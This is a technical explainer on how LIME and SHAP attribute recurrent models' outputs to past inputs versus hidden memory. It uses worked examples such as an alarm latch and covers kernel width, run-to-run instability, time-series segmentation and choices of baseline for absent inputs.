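# SHAP, LIME and the problem of tracing a recurrent model's decisions to its memory

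## Recurrent models, their memory and post hoc explanation

A recurrent model is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for explaining a trained model's output by scoring each input's contribution to it. LIME fits a simple model to the trained model's behaviour near one case, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

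Scores of this kind are easiest to interpret when a model takes all its inputs at once. In a recurrent model, an early input can affect a later output through the model's memory. Suppose a customer changes a password on Monday, and on Thursday the bank's model flags a transfer. The password change may get a high score, but the score doesn't show what the model stored on Monday, which numbers in its memory held that information, or whether those numbers contributed to Thursday's flag.

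### The hidden state and the readout

Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ and $y_t$ for the output. A recurrent model consists of two functions:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t).$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state. $F$ computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and $G$, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output or an action. After training, the parameters of both functions are fixed and the same $F$ and $G$ apply at every step, so anything the model retains about a particular customer or patient must be stored in $h_t$. If an early input leaves a pattern in $h_t$ that persists to later steps, that pattern is the input's memory trace.

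The hidden state $h_t$ has a fixed size, so the model has to compress a sequence that can grow without limit. Information from many inputs ends up in the same numbers, and $h_{50}$ contains no record of which part of it came from $x_3$.

The simplest choice of $F$ multiplies the old state and the new input by learned matrices, adds the results and passes the sum through a squashing function $\sigma$: $h_t = \sigma(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls this design fragile because one vector has to keep old information, absorb new information and expose the relevant part at the same time. The network is also hard to train over long spans, because the training signal passes back through the recurrent matrix at every step and tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA,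 VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, a benchmark on hospital data from September 2026, puts the plain network's practical reach at roughly 10 to 15 steps.

### Gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and splits those jobs up. It keeps a separate cell state $c_t$ for storage and controls access to it with gates. A gate is a learned factor, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much the model writes to memory, keeps in it or reads from it. In the notation of Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the equations are:

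$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_{x\tilde c}x_t + W_{h\tilde c}h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde c})\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $\tilde c_t$ enters the cell state, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state passes into $h_t$.

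The fifth line is the important one because it lets an entry of $c_t$ keep its value almost unchanged when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0. But small departures from 1 compound over many steps. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves 37% of a stored value after 100 steps, and a gate of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%.

An LSTM passes both $c_t$ and $h_t$ to the next step, so its hidden state in the general sense is the pair, although the literature often uses that name for $h_t$ alone. The distinction matters for explanation because the readout uses only $h_t$. The cell state can therefore hold information for a long time without affecting any output until the output gate opens.

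The gated recurrent unit (GRU) behaves similarly to an LSTM but has a single state vector, two gates and about a quarter fewer parameters at the same size.

### Linear recurrent models

An LSTM's gates depend on $h_{t-1}$, so a computer must process the steps in order. In a linear recurrent model, the new state is a linear function of the old one, and any gates depend on the current input alone. One processor can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and the two results can then be combined. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, describe such models as orders of magnitude faster in practice than classical recurrent networks.

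The state of a linear recurrent model may be a matrix. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out several of these designs in a common notation. In the simplest, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, all of them vectors. Leaving out a transformation that the model may first apply to keys and queries, the memory $W_t$ works like this:

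$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t.$$

Each step adds one key-value product to the matrix, and a query reads from the whole matrix. Suppose the memory holds two pairs whose keys have length 1, and the query equals $k_1$. The read then returns $v_1 + (k_2^\top k_1)\,v_2$, which is exactly $v_1$ if the keys are perpendicular and otherwise includes some of $v_2$. At most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be mutually perpendicular, so a long text is bound to cause this mixing, which Cerruti and colleagues call interference. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet reduce interference. Gated DeltaNet fades old contents and writes only a correction to what the memory already returns for a key.

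Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, lists Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 as designs in which every token writes a matrix-shaped update of this general sort.

### Where recurrent models are in use

Fraud scoring has relied on recurrent models for years, but transformers, which compare each item in a sequence directly with earlier ones, are now serious competitors. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, worked with a GRU-based model that detected bank account takeovers at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai. At Visa, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, found GRUs inferior to a transformer for modelling card transactions. The transformer's advantage is less clear on shorter histories. In *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), an LSTM that processed each history in both directions scored 0.9979 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, about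 level with the transformers. The paper expresses doubt that this would hold in production, where a history can run to several thousand events. IBM based the speed figures for its z17 mainframe on an LSTM that scores synthetic card payments, which is evidence that IBM regards this as a typical workload, but only weak evidence of what banks run.

Patient monitoring suits recurrent models because the trend often matters more than the latest reading. A network without memory treats each window of data separately. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* points out that such a network can miss a decline towards low blood oxygen over several hours unless someone builds that trend into its inputs. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, from 2026, tested a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM on records of patients on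 ventilators. *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU*, from 2025, combined a GRU with boosted decision trees and used SHAP to explain the predictions. It proposed alerting a nurse at a predicted probability above 0.65, the intensive-care team above 0.80 and a physician above 0.90. A physician who receives such an alert has good reason to ask which hours of the record produced the prediction.

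Agents that see only part of their surroundings need memory because the current observation does not determine the best action. A robot at a junction may need to remember a sign it passed a minute ago. The full history of observations and actions is enough in principle, but it keeps growing. Wang and colleagues describe a recurrent memory that condenses this history into a fixed-size summary for the part of the agent that picks actions. In their own agents, the current observation could also reach that part directly, through a connection that bypassed the memory.

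The largest recurrent models of 2026 are hybrid language models. Most of their layers are recurrent, and the rest use full attention, the transformer's method of comparing each token directly with all earlier ones. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, call this the leading approach among state-of-the-art models with downloadable weights. The four hybrids they study most closely have between three and nine recurrent layers for every attention layer. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lists eight blocks, each with three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and one attention layer. Each of the 24 recurrent layers has 32 memory matrices of 128 by 128, so the model's recurrent memory holds about 12.6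 million numbers, whether the text so far is a hundred tokens long or a quarter of a million.

For a hybrid as a whole, $y_t = G(h_t)$ no longer holds, because the attention layers keep their own record of earlier tokens. A fact from the start of a document can reach the output through the recurrent memory, through attention, or through both. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026) reports finding no earlier work that had separated the contributions of the two kinds of layer when a hybrid retrieves information from its context. Researchers also can't readily change the mix of layers after training to find out, because the initial training run fixes their ratio and placement, as *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes.

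### Post hoc attribution

Post hoc attribution takes an already trained model and scores parts of its input, or of the model itself, by their contribution to one output. For a sequence of $T$ steps with $N$ features each, Ismail and colleagues define the task as finding the contribution of each feature at each step to a chosen output, which gives $T \times N$ scores. Two days of hourly readings on 20 vital signs and laboratory values would give 960 scores for one prediction.

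A post hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. Some post hoc methods are also model-agnostic, meaning that they need only feed in inputs and observe outputs. Bento and colleagues wanted both properties because Feedzai serves many clients with different systems, and an analyst may have access to a model only through an interface that returns scores. However, a method restricted to inputs and outputs has no direct access to the hidden state $h_t$.

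A local explanation concerns one output, such as the score of a single declined payment, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of cases. Analysts often build global explanations by averaging each feature's local contributions, which can mislead. If a late-night login raises the fraud score for half the customers and lowers it equally for the rest, its average contribution is zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but no longer shows whether the login raised or lowered the score.

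A standard explainer that is given only the newest event in a recurrent model's input will score only that event's features. Bento and colleagues object that this disregards the earlier events, although the model relies on them through its hidden state.

### Three questions about one decision

Explanations of recurrent models tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

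To find out which past inputs changed the output, one replaces an input such as $x_3$, runs the sequence again and compares the outputs. The result depends on the replacement, but one does not have to look inside the model. SHAP and LIME are methods of this kind when analysts apply them to a sequence of inputs.

The hidden state $h_t$ contains a given fact if someone could recover that fact from it. Suppose a model whose memory is two numbers, $h = (a, b)$, where $b$ records the hour of the last login and the readout is $y = a$. Anyone can recover the hour exactly from $b$, but the readout does not use it.

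To find out which of those contents a decision used, one has to change the hidden state itself in the middle of a run and observe the output. Changing $a$ changes $y$, while changing $b$ has no effect at this step. This result applies only to one decision at one time, because $b$ may still affect a later decision if $F$ feeds it into $a$.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a fraud model's memory might be a single running level of suspicion. If a password change raises that level enough to push Thursday's transfer over the threshold, the password change has altered the output. But the hidden state contains no record of a password change, only a higher number that a dozen other events could have produced.

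Good performance does not solve the problem of tracing a recurrent model's decisions to its memory. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's score in a game measures its memory only indirectly, and that few studies had directly addressed how a model constructs what it remembers.

### The alarm latch

A model with one number of memory is small enough to work through by hand. Think of a latch on an alarm panel, which goes on at the first alarm and stays on. The inputs are 0 (quiet) or 1 (alarm), the memory starts at $h_0 = 0$, and

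$$h_t = h_{t-1} + (1 - h_{t-1})\,x_t.$$

The output is the memory after three steps, $h_3$. The factor $1 - h_{t-1}$ gates writes to the memory, allowing them in full when the memory is empty and blocking them when it is full. The steps for the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$ are as follows.

| Step | Input $x_t$ | Memory before | Amount written, $(1-h_{t-1})x_t$ | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
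| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1. The first alarm sets the memory, and the third input writes nothing because the memory is already full.

Rearranging the update as $h_t = (1 - x_t)\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ shows that the latch is a linear recurrent model. In this form, the third input seems to erase a 1 and put another in its place. The third input writes nothing in the sense that the net change to the memory is zero in both versions.

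Of the eight possible input sequences, only $(0, 0, 0)$ ends with the memory at 0. The other seven end at 1, so someone who saw only $h_3 = 1$ could tell that there had been at least one alarm, but not how many there were or when they came.

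## What LIME estimates

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain one prediction of any classifier. The analyst switches off parts of the input in many random combinations, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which parts stayed on. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

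### The algorithm

1. Divide the input into $d$ parts that a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues used words for text and patches of similar pixels for images. In a customer's history, the parts might be single events.
2. Draw random masks. A mask $z'$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, in which 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it.
3. Turn each mask into an input $z$ that the model can read. A removed image patch becomes grey, for example, and a removed sensor reading might become zero.
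4. Run the model $f$ on each masked input and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
5. Weight each masked input by its closeness to the original.
6. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients to the weighted outputs, and report those coefficients.

The objective in the 2016 paper is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

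Here $g$ is the surrogate, a simple model that approximates $f$ near the input $x$, and $G$ is the family of possible surrogates. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared gaps between surrogate and model. The proximity kernel $\pi_x$ gives less weight to gaps at a greater distance $D$ from $x$, and the kernel width $s$ sets how fast the weight falls. The complexity penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate with $K$ or fewer nonzero coefficients and infinite for any other. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those parts by least squares.

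A coefficient $w_j$ is the amount by which the surrogate's output changes when part $j$ goes from absent to present. It estimates a kind of average effect of part $j$ on the model's output over the masks the analyst drew, with more weight on masks closer to the original input. This can differ a good deal from the effect of deleting part $j$ alone from the original input. The coefficients and the intercept also need not add up to the model's output.

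A recurrent model processes each masked sequence from the first step and builds a new hidden state, but LIME keeps only the final output.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some ways of dividing an input into parts don't suit some models. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Similarly, a recurrent fraud model might react to a password change followed by a transfer, but not to the same events in the opposite order. LIME's masks remove events but never reorder them, so the coefficients can't express this rule.

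### The latch

The alarm latch from the previous section switches on at the first alarm and stays on. For the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$ it outputs 1. Each time step is a part, and the baseline is 0. The second input is already 0, so replacing it with the baseline changes nothing, and each row below covers two of the eight masks.

| First alarm | Alarm at step 3 | Latch output | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
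| on | on | 1 | 5/4 |
| on | off | 1 | 3/4 |
| off | on | 1 | 3/4 |
| off | off | 0 | 1/4 |

With all eight masks weighted equally, least squares gives coefficients of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 and an intercept of 1/4. The surrogate is wrong by 1/4 on every mask, including the original input, where it returns 5/4 instead of 1. A linear formula can't represent the rule that either alarm is enough, so the fit gives each alarm a coefficient of 1/2.

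Now narrow the kernel. Let $D^2$ be the number of inputs switched off, and write $q = e^{-1/s^2}$. Each alarm's coefficient is then

$$w_1 = w_3 = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

With a very wide kernel, LIME gives each alarm a score of 1/2. The score falls to 0.27 at a width of 1 and to 0.02 at a width of 0.5. As the width approaches 0, both scores go to 0 and the intercept goes to 1. The nearest masks each delete one input, and the latch still outputs 1 on all of them because at least one alarm remains, so a constant surrogate fits them exactly.

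The analyst therefore chooses what counts as "local". Narrowing the kernel changes the alarms' scores from explaining the output to explaining none of it, even though the latch and its input stay the same. A security officer who read the narrow-kernel scores would conclude that the panel had lit up without an alarm.

If the distance treats all steps alike, LIME gives the two alarms equal scores at any kernel width, because swapping them leaves every output in the table unchanged. The scores are equal even though only the first alarm wrote to the latch's memory.

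How to measure distance between real sequences is also an open question. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, ask whether "local" should mean neighbouring moments or moments with a similar past. DIANNA, a software package for explaining models, offers cosine distance, Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to align them before comparing them. Cosine is the default, so presumably most users get it.

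### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so its coefficients are estimates. Several papers have derived the values that the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied LIME on tables of numbers. There, LIME sorts each feature's training values into bins, four by default, and counts a feature as present when a sample's value falls into the same bin as the original's, so it needs no baseline. They proved that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that feature, so a feature the model ignores gets a score near zero, as it should.

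But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg used the example $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that $f$ ignores. The two active features have slopes of equal size, but LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared while the first remained. This is worse than the latch's behaviour, where both scores shrink together, and it happens even though $f$ is already linear.

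A follow-up by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses the default software. The good result for linear functions also holds for it, but LIME can produce misleading artefacts when a model divides the input space into regions, as decision trees do. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a related failure on a piecewise model, where LIME has difficulty detecting the variables that matter locally.

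The theory for text is closer to the case of a sequence with removable events. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that the coefficients concentrate around a fixed vector, leaving aside the step that selects $K$ words. Their guarantee is very weak at the default kernel width, $\nu = 0.25$, because the number of masks it requires includes a factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is then about $10^{69}$. In practice, far fewer masks are enough. When they ran LIME 100 times with the usual 5,000 masks on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the predicted values.

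With a very wide kernel and a long text, the limit has a readable form. Up to a constant, the coefficient of word $j$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ present}].$$

A word scores highly if the model's average output with that word present exceeds the typical average for the other words. The limit is also linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The latch's scores can therefore be found by adding the scores from each term of its output on the masks, $z'_1 + z'_3 - z'_1 z'_3$. The first two terms give each alarm a score of 1, and the product term subtracts 1/2 from each.

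LIME's scores also depend on how the masks are drawn. The default text version first picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely, and then picks which ones. With three parts, a third of the draws delete everything. Applied to the latch with a very wide kernel, this scheme gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 2/3. The quiet second input gets a positive score, although it doesn't affect the output under any mask, because the empty mask accounts for most of the zero outputs and a mask that keeps the second input can't be empty. Mardaoui and Garreau show that errors of this kind shrink in proportion to $1/d$ when the kernel is wide. They are small for a 35-word review but can be substantial for a sequence cut into four or five segments.

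Changing the kernel width can even reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled. A highly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but the analyst usually doesn't know how curved the model is, and the curvature can vary from one input to the next.

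*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that LIME's coefficients for a smooth model resemble integrated gradients summed over each image patch. Integrated gradients is a separate method that accumulates the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

### Variation between runs

The most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME*, is instability, meaning that repeated runs on the same input give different results. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that a small change in a coefficient between runs can flip the attribution of an image region. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as fairly robust to sampling noise, but later work mostly disagrees. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) classifies the many proposed repairs by what they modify and which problem they address. One of them, DLIME, replaces random sampling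 with clustering.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how consistently LIME ranks the parts of an input by running it repeatedly with the same model, input and parts, then averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. An average of 1 means that every run ranked the parts in the same order.

The latch shows how to read such a number. If the analyst draws $n$ masks at random, with all eight equally likely, each alarm's score has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. This is 0.05 for 100 masks and 0.007 for 5,000, both small compared with a score of 0.5. However, the two alarms tie exactly, so each is equally likely to rank higher, however many masks the analyst draws. Two runs that order the alarms differently have a rank correlation of 0.5, and the average over many pairs of runs is about 0.75. With 5,000 masks, the ranking therefore looks unstable even though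 the scores are accurate to about two decimal places.

LIME's random choice between nearly tied inputs does harm when the explanation has to be short. With $K = 1$, LIME selects the first alarm as the cause in about half the runs and the alarm at step 3 in the rest. Fixing the random seed hides this variation, but the choice is just as arbitrary. Near-ties are likely to be common in monitoring data, since two blood-pressure readings taken ten minutes apart often carry almost the same information.

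### What counts as a part of a sequence

Removing one reading out of a thousand may barely change a model's output, so most adaptations of LIME to sequences group neighbouring time steps into segments and switch whole segments on and off. In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach (2022) frame the design problem as three questions: which parts of a time series are meaningful, how to remove one realistically, and what counts as a neighbourhood.

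Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, concentrated on the first of these, for forecasting models. Their simplest option cuts the series into windows of equal length. Another uses windows that grow exponentially, roughly 1, 3, 7 and 20 steps, with the longest at the end. That gives the latest steps the coarsest treatment, an odd fit for a forecaster that leans on recent values. The remaining options follow the data:

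- The slope method computes, for every short stretch of the series, the distance to its most similar stretch elsewhere. It cuts where that distance changes sharply.
- The bin methods use the same distances but group stretches whose distances are of similar size.
- The SAX method replaces each value with a letter for its range and cuts wherever the letter changes, so *aaabbaccc* becomes four segments.

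Schlegel and colleagues tested these on air-quality and traffic data with three networks, one of them an LSTM. They checked whether replacing the highest-scoring time points made the forecast worse than replacing random ones. Equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 steps, and the slope method did better on inputs of 72. None of the options seemed to work for one non-recurrent network on the traffic data, and they thought that network's poor forecasts might be the reason. They called the results preliminary, and it's hard to infer a general rule from two input lengths.

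LIMESegment, described in the University of Würzburg's *lecture 5*, specifies how to divide a time series into segments, how to remove a segment and how to weight the samples. It slides a window along the series and finds, for each position, the other position whose values correlate with it most strongly. If that is the next position, the two join the same segment. A second pass adjusts the boundaries by comparing the ratio of mean to spread on either side, until the analyst's chosen number of segments remains. The method removes a segment by replacing it with a persistent background frequency taken from the series itself, and it weights samples by dynamic time warping. The lecture warns that results depend heavily on the segmentation and the sampling, and it reports no known theory for this version comparable to the work on text.

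The broadest comparison of segmentation methods concerns SHAP rather than LIME, but the two can switch the same segments on and off. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of segmenting across four classifiers, and equal-length segments usually performed best, with some notable exceptions. It also found that scores should account for segment length. A score of 0.6 is 0.2 per step over three steps but 0.02 per step over thirty, so a heat map that ignores length will exaggerate long segments.

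Records of events need different boundaries from sensor readings. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, explained an LSTM that predicts how loan applications end. They argue that methods built for time series can split one stage of an application or merge two unrelated ones, so they place boundaries where one activity rarely follows another. *L2GTX* (2026) moves further from the original series by using rises, falls, peaks and troughs as the parts. It groups similar features of this kind across the masked samples and fits the surrogate to the number in each group, so a coefficient describes the effect of one more feature in that group.

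Regrouping the parts of an input can change LIME's scores greatly. Text LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once. If the latch's input is treated as a text made of the two words "alarm" and "quiet", removing "alarm" removes both alarms, and the latch outputs 0. "Alarm" then scores 1 and "quiet" scores 0, at every kernel width that leaves the other masks some weight. When the time steps were separate parts, a narrow kernel gave the same alarms a score of nearly 0.

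A part can also be a frequency. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) put an inverse Fourier transform in front of a trained model so that an analyst can switch off one frequency at a time. This suits a feature such as a daily rhythm, which is spread over every time point but sits in a single frequency. Mathematically, a pattern confined to 10 time points in a series of 500 steps must occupy at least 50 frequencies. So if an explanation picks out a few time points and a few frequencies for the same prediction, the time points and frequencies can't represent the same feature.

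Rezaei and colleagues tested five networks, none of them recurrent, and found that LIME's paired explanations broke a version of this limit in 64% to 100% of samples, depending on the model and the data. They blame the cap of $K$ parts, which makes every explanation look concentrated even when the feature is a wave that runs through the whole series. In one example they averaged 100 runs with different random seeds, and the full wave reappeared in the scores. This fix takes little compute for a short series, but each run has to process its own set of masked inputs.

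## What SHAP estimates

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a model's output for one case and a reference output among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), partly because LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen by rules of thumb. SHAP sets the weights using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

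### Orders of arrival

Imagine that a company's profit depends on which employees come to work. They arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in profit that their arrival causes. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders.

In a model, the inputs take the employees' place. A coalition $S$ is a set of inputs that keep their real values while the rest count as absent, and the value function $v$ gives the model's output for each coalition. With $n$ inputs, the set of which is $N$, the score of input $i$ is

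$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\bigr] = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of inputs that arrive before $i$. The second sum groups the orders by the coalition that $i$ joins. The inputs ahead of $i$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders and those behind it in $(n-|S|-1)!$.

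For the alarm latch on the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$, with 0 standing in for every absent input, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival (steps) | Output after each arrival | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | step 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | step 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | step 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | step 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | step 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | step 3 |

Each alarm gets a credit of 1 in half the orders, so the scores are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. They add up to 1, which is the change in output from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$.

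The order of arrival is independent of the order in time. When step 3 arrives before step 1, the latch runs on a sequence without the first alarm, so the alarm at step 3 switches it on. Step 3's whole score comes from such sequences, even though it wrote nothing to memory in the real sequence.

### The properties that single it out

Shapley's formula is the only one with all four of these properties:

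- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output with everything present minus the output with everything absent.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Linearity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives a score of 0 to any part that the case lacks. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, the input's score can't fall. LIME lacks local accuracy, so its formula could return 5/4 for the latch's output of 1.

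Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In one, three men together earn a dollar for each question their best scorer answers correctly. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. (The latch is the same kind of game, since its output is the largest of its inputs.) People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a rival method for neural networks. This is decent evidence that the rule matches a common idea of a fair share, but it doesn't show whether the scores help anyone predict what a network will do.

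These properties constrain $v$, but the analyst still has to decide how to get $v$ from the model $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found so many ways to do this, with such different results, that they called the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as an argument for any one of them.

### What stands in for an absent input

Most models can't run with an input missing, so absent inputs have to be replaced. Three value functions are common. Here $x_S$ is the part of the case that the coalition keeps, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs.

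- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Each absent input takes its value from one reference case $x'$.
- Interventional, or marginal: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The absent inputs take values from the data, drawn without regard to the inputs kept.
- Conditional, or observational: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The absent inputs take values from the data that are plausible given the inputs kept.

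A fixed baseline is simple but often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a linear model that takes gender as an input. With an all-zero baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. In a patient's record, a baseline heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped.

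The interventional score is the average of the fixed-baseline scores over baselines drawn from the data. It explains why the output differs from the model's average output, and this explanation can be very different from one based on a single reference case. Suppose that each of the latch's three inputs is an alarm half the time, independently of the others. The average output is then 7/8, so the scores for $(1, 0, 1)$ add up to only 1/8. Each alarm scores 1/12, and the quiet step 2 scores −1/24 because learning that step 2 was quiet makes a lit panel less likely. If alarms are rare, the scores return to nearly 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

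When the inputs are independent, as in this example, the interventional and conditional versions agree.

### A copied input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case in which the two differ. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. The input to be explained is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

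| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input kept | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only $x_1$ kept | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ kept | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two columns differ only in the row where only $x_2$ is kept. When $x_2$ is 1 in the data, $x_1$ is always 1 too, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional version draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so its average is 1/2. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

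The dilution gets worse with more copies. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that when a feature has $m$ identical copies and the classifier uses only one, the conditional score of that copy falls to $1/m$ of what it would be alone, and the other copies get the rest.

Neighbouring time steps often have nearly the same values. Suppose a monitor records a heart rate every minute, the rate barely changes for half an hour, and a recurrent model stores only the last of the 30 readings. Conditional SHAP would give each reading roughly a thirtieth of the credit, including the 29 the model did not store. A conditional score for an early step is therefore not evidence that the model stored anything from it.

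### Which version is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which yields the interventional average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is itself the right definition.

Their argument is causal. A patient's true heart rate is related to their true blood pressure, but a program receives the two as separate numbers, and changing one doesn't change the other. To find an input's effect on the output, one sets its value and averages the output while the other inputs vary as they normally do. This is the interventional average. It requires no knowledge of causes in the patient's body, because the only causal claim is that a program's inputs cause its output.

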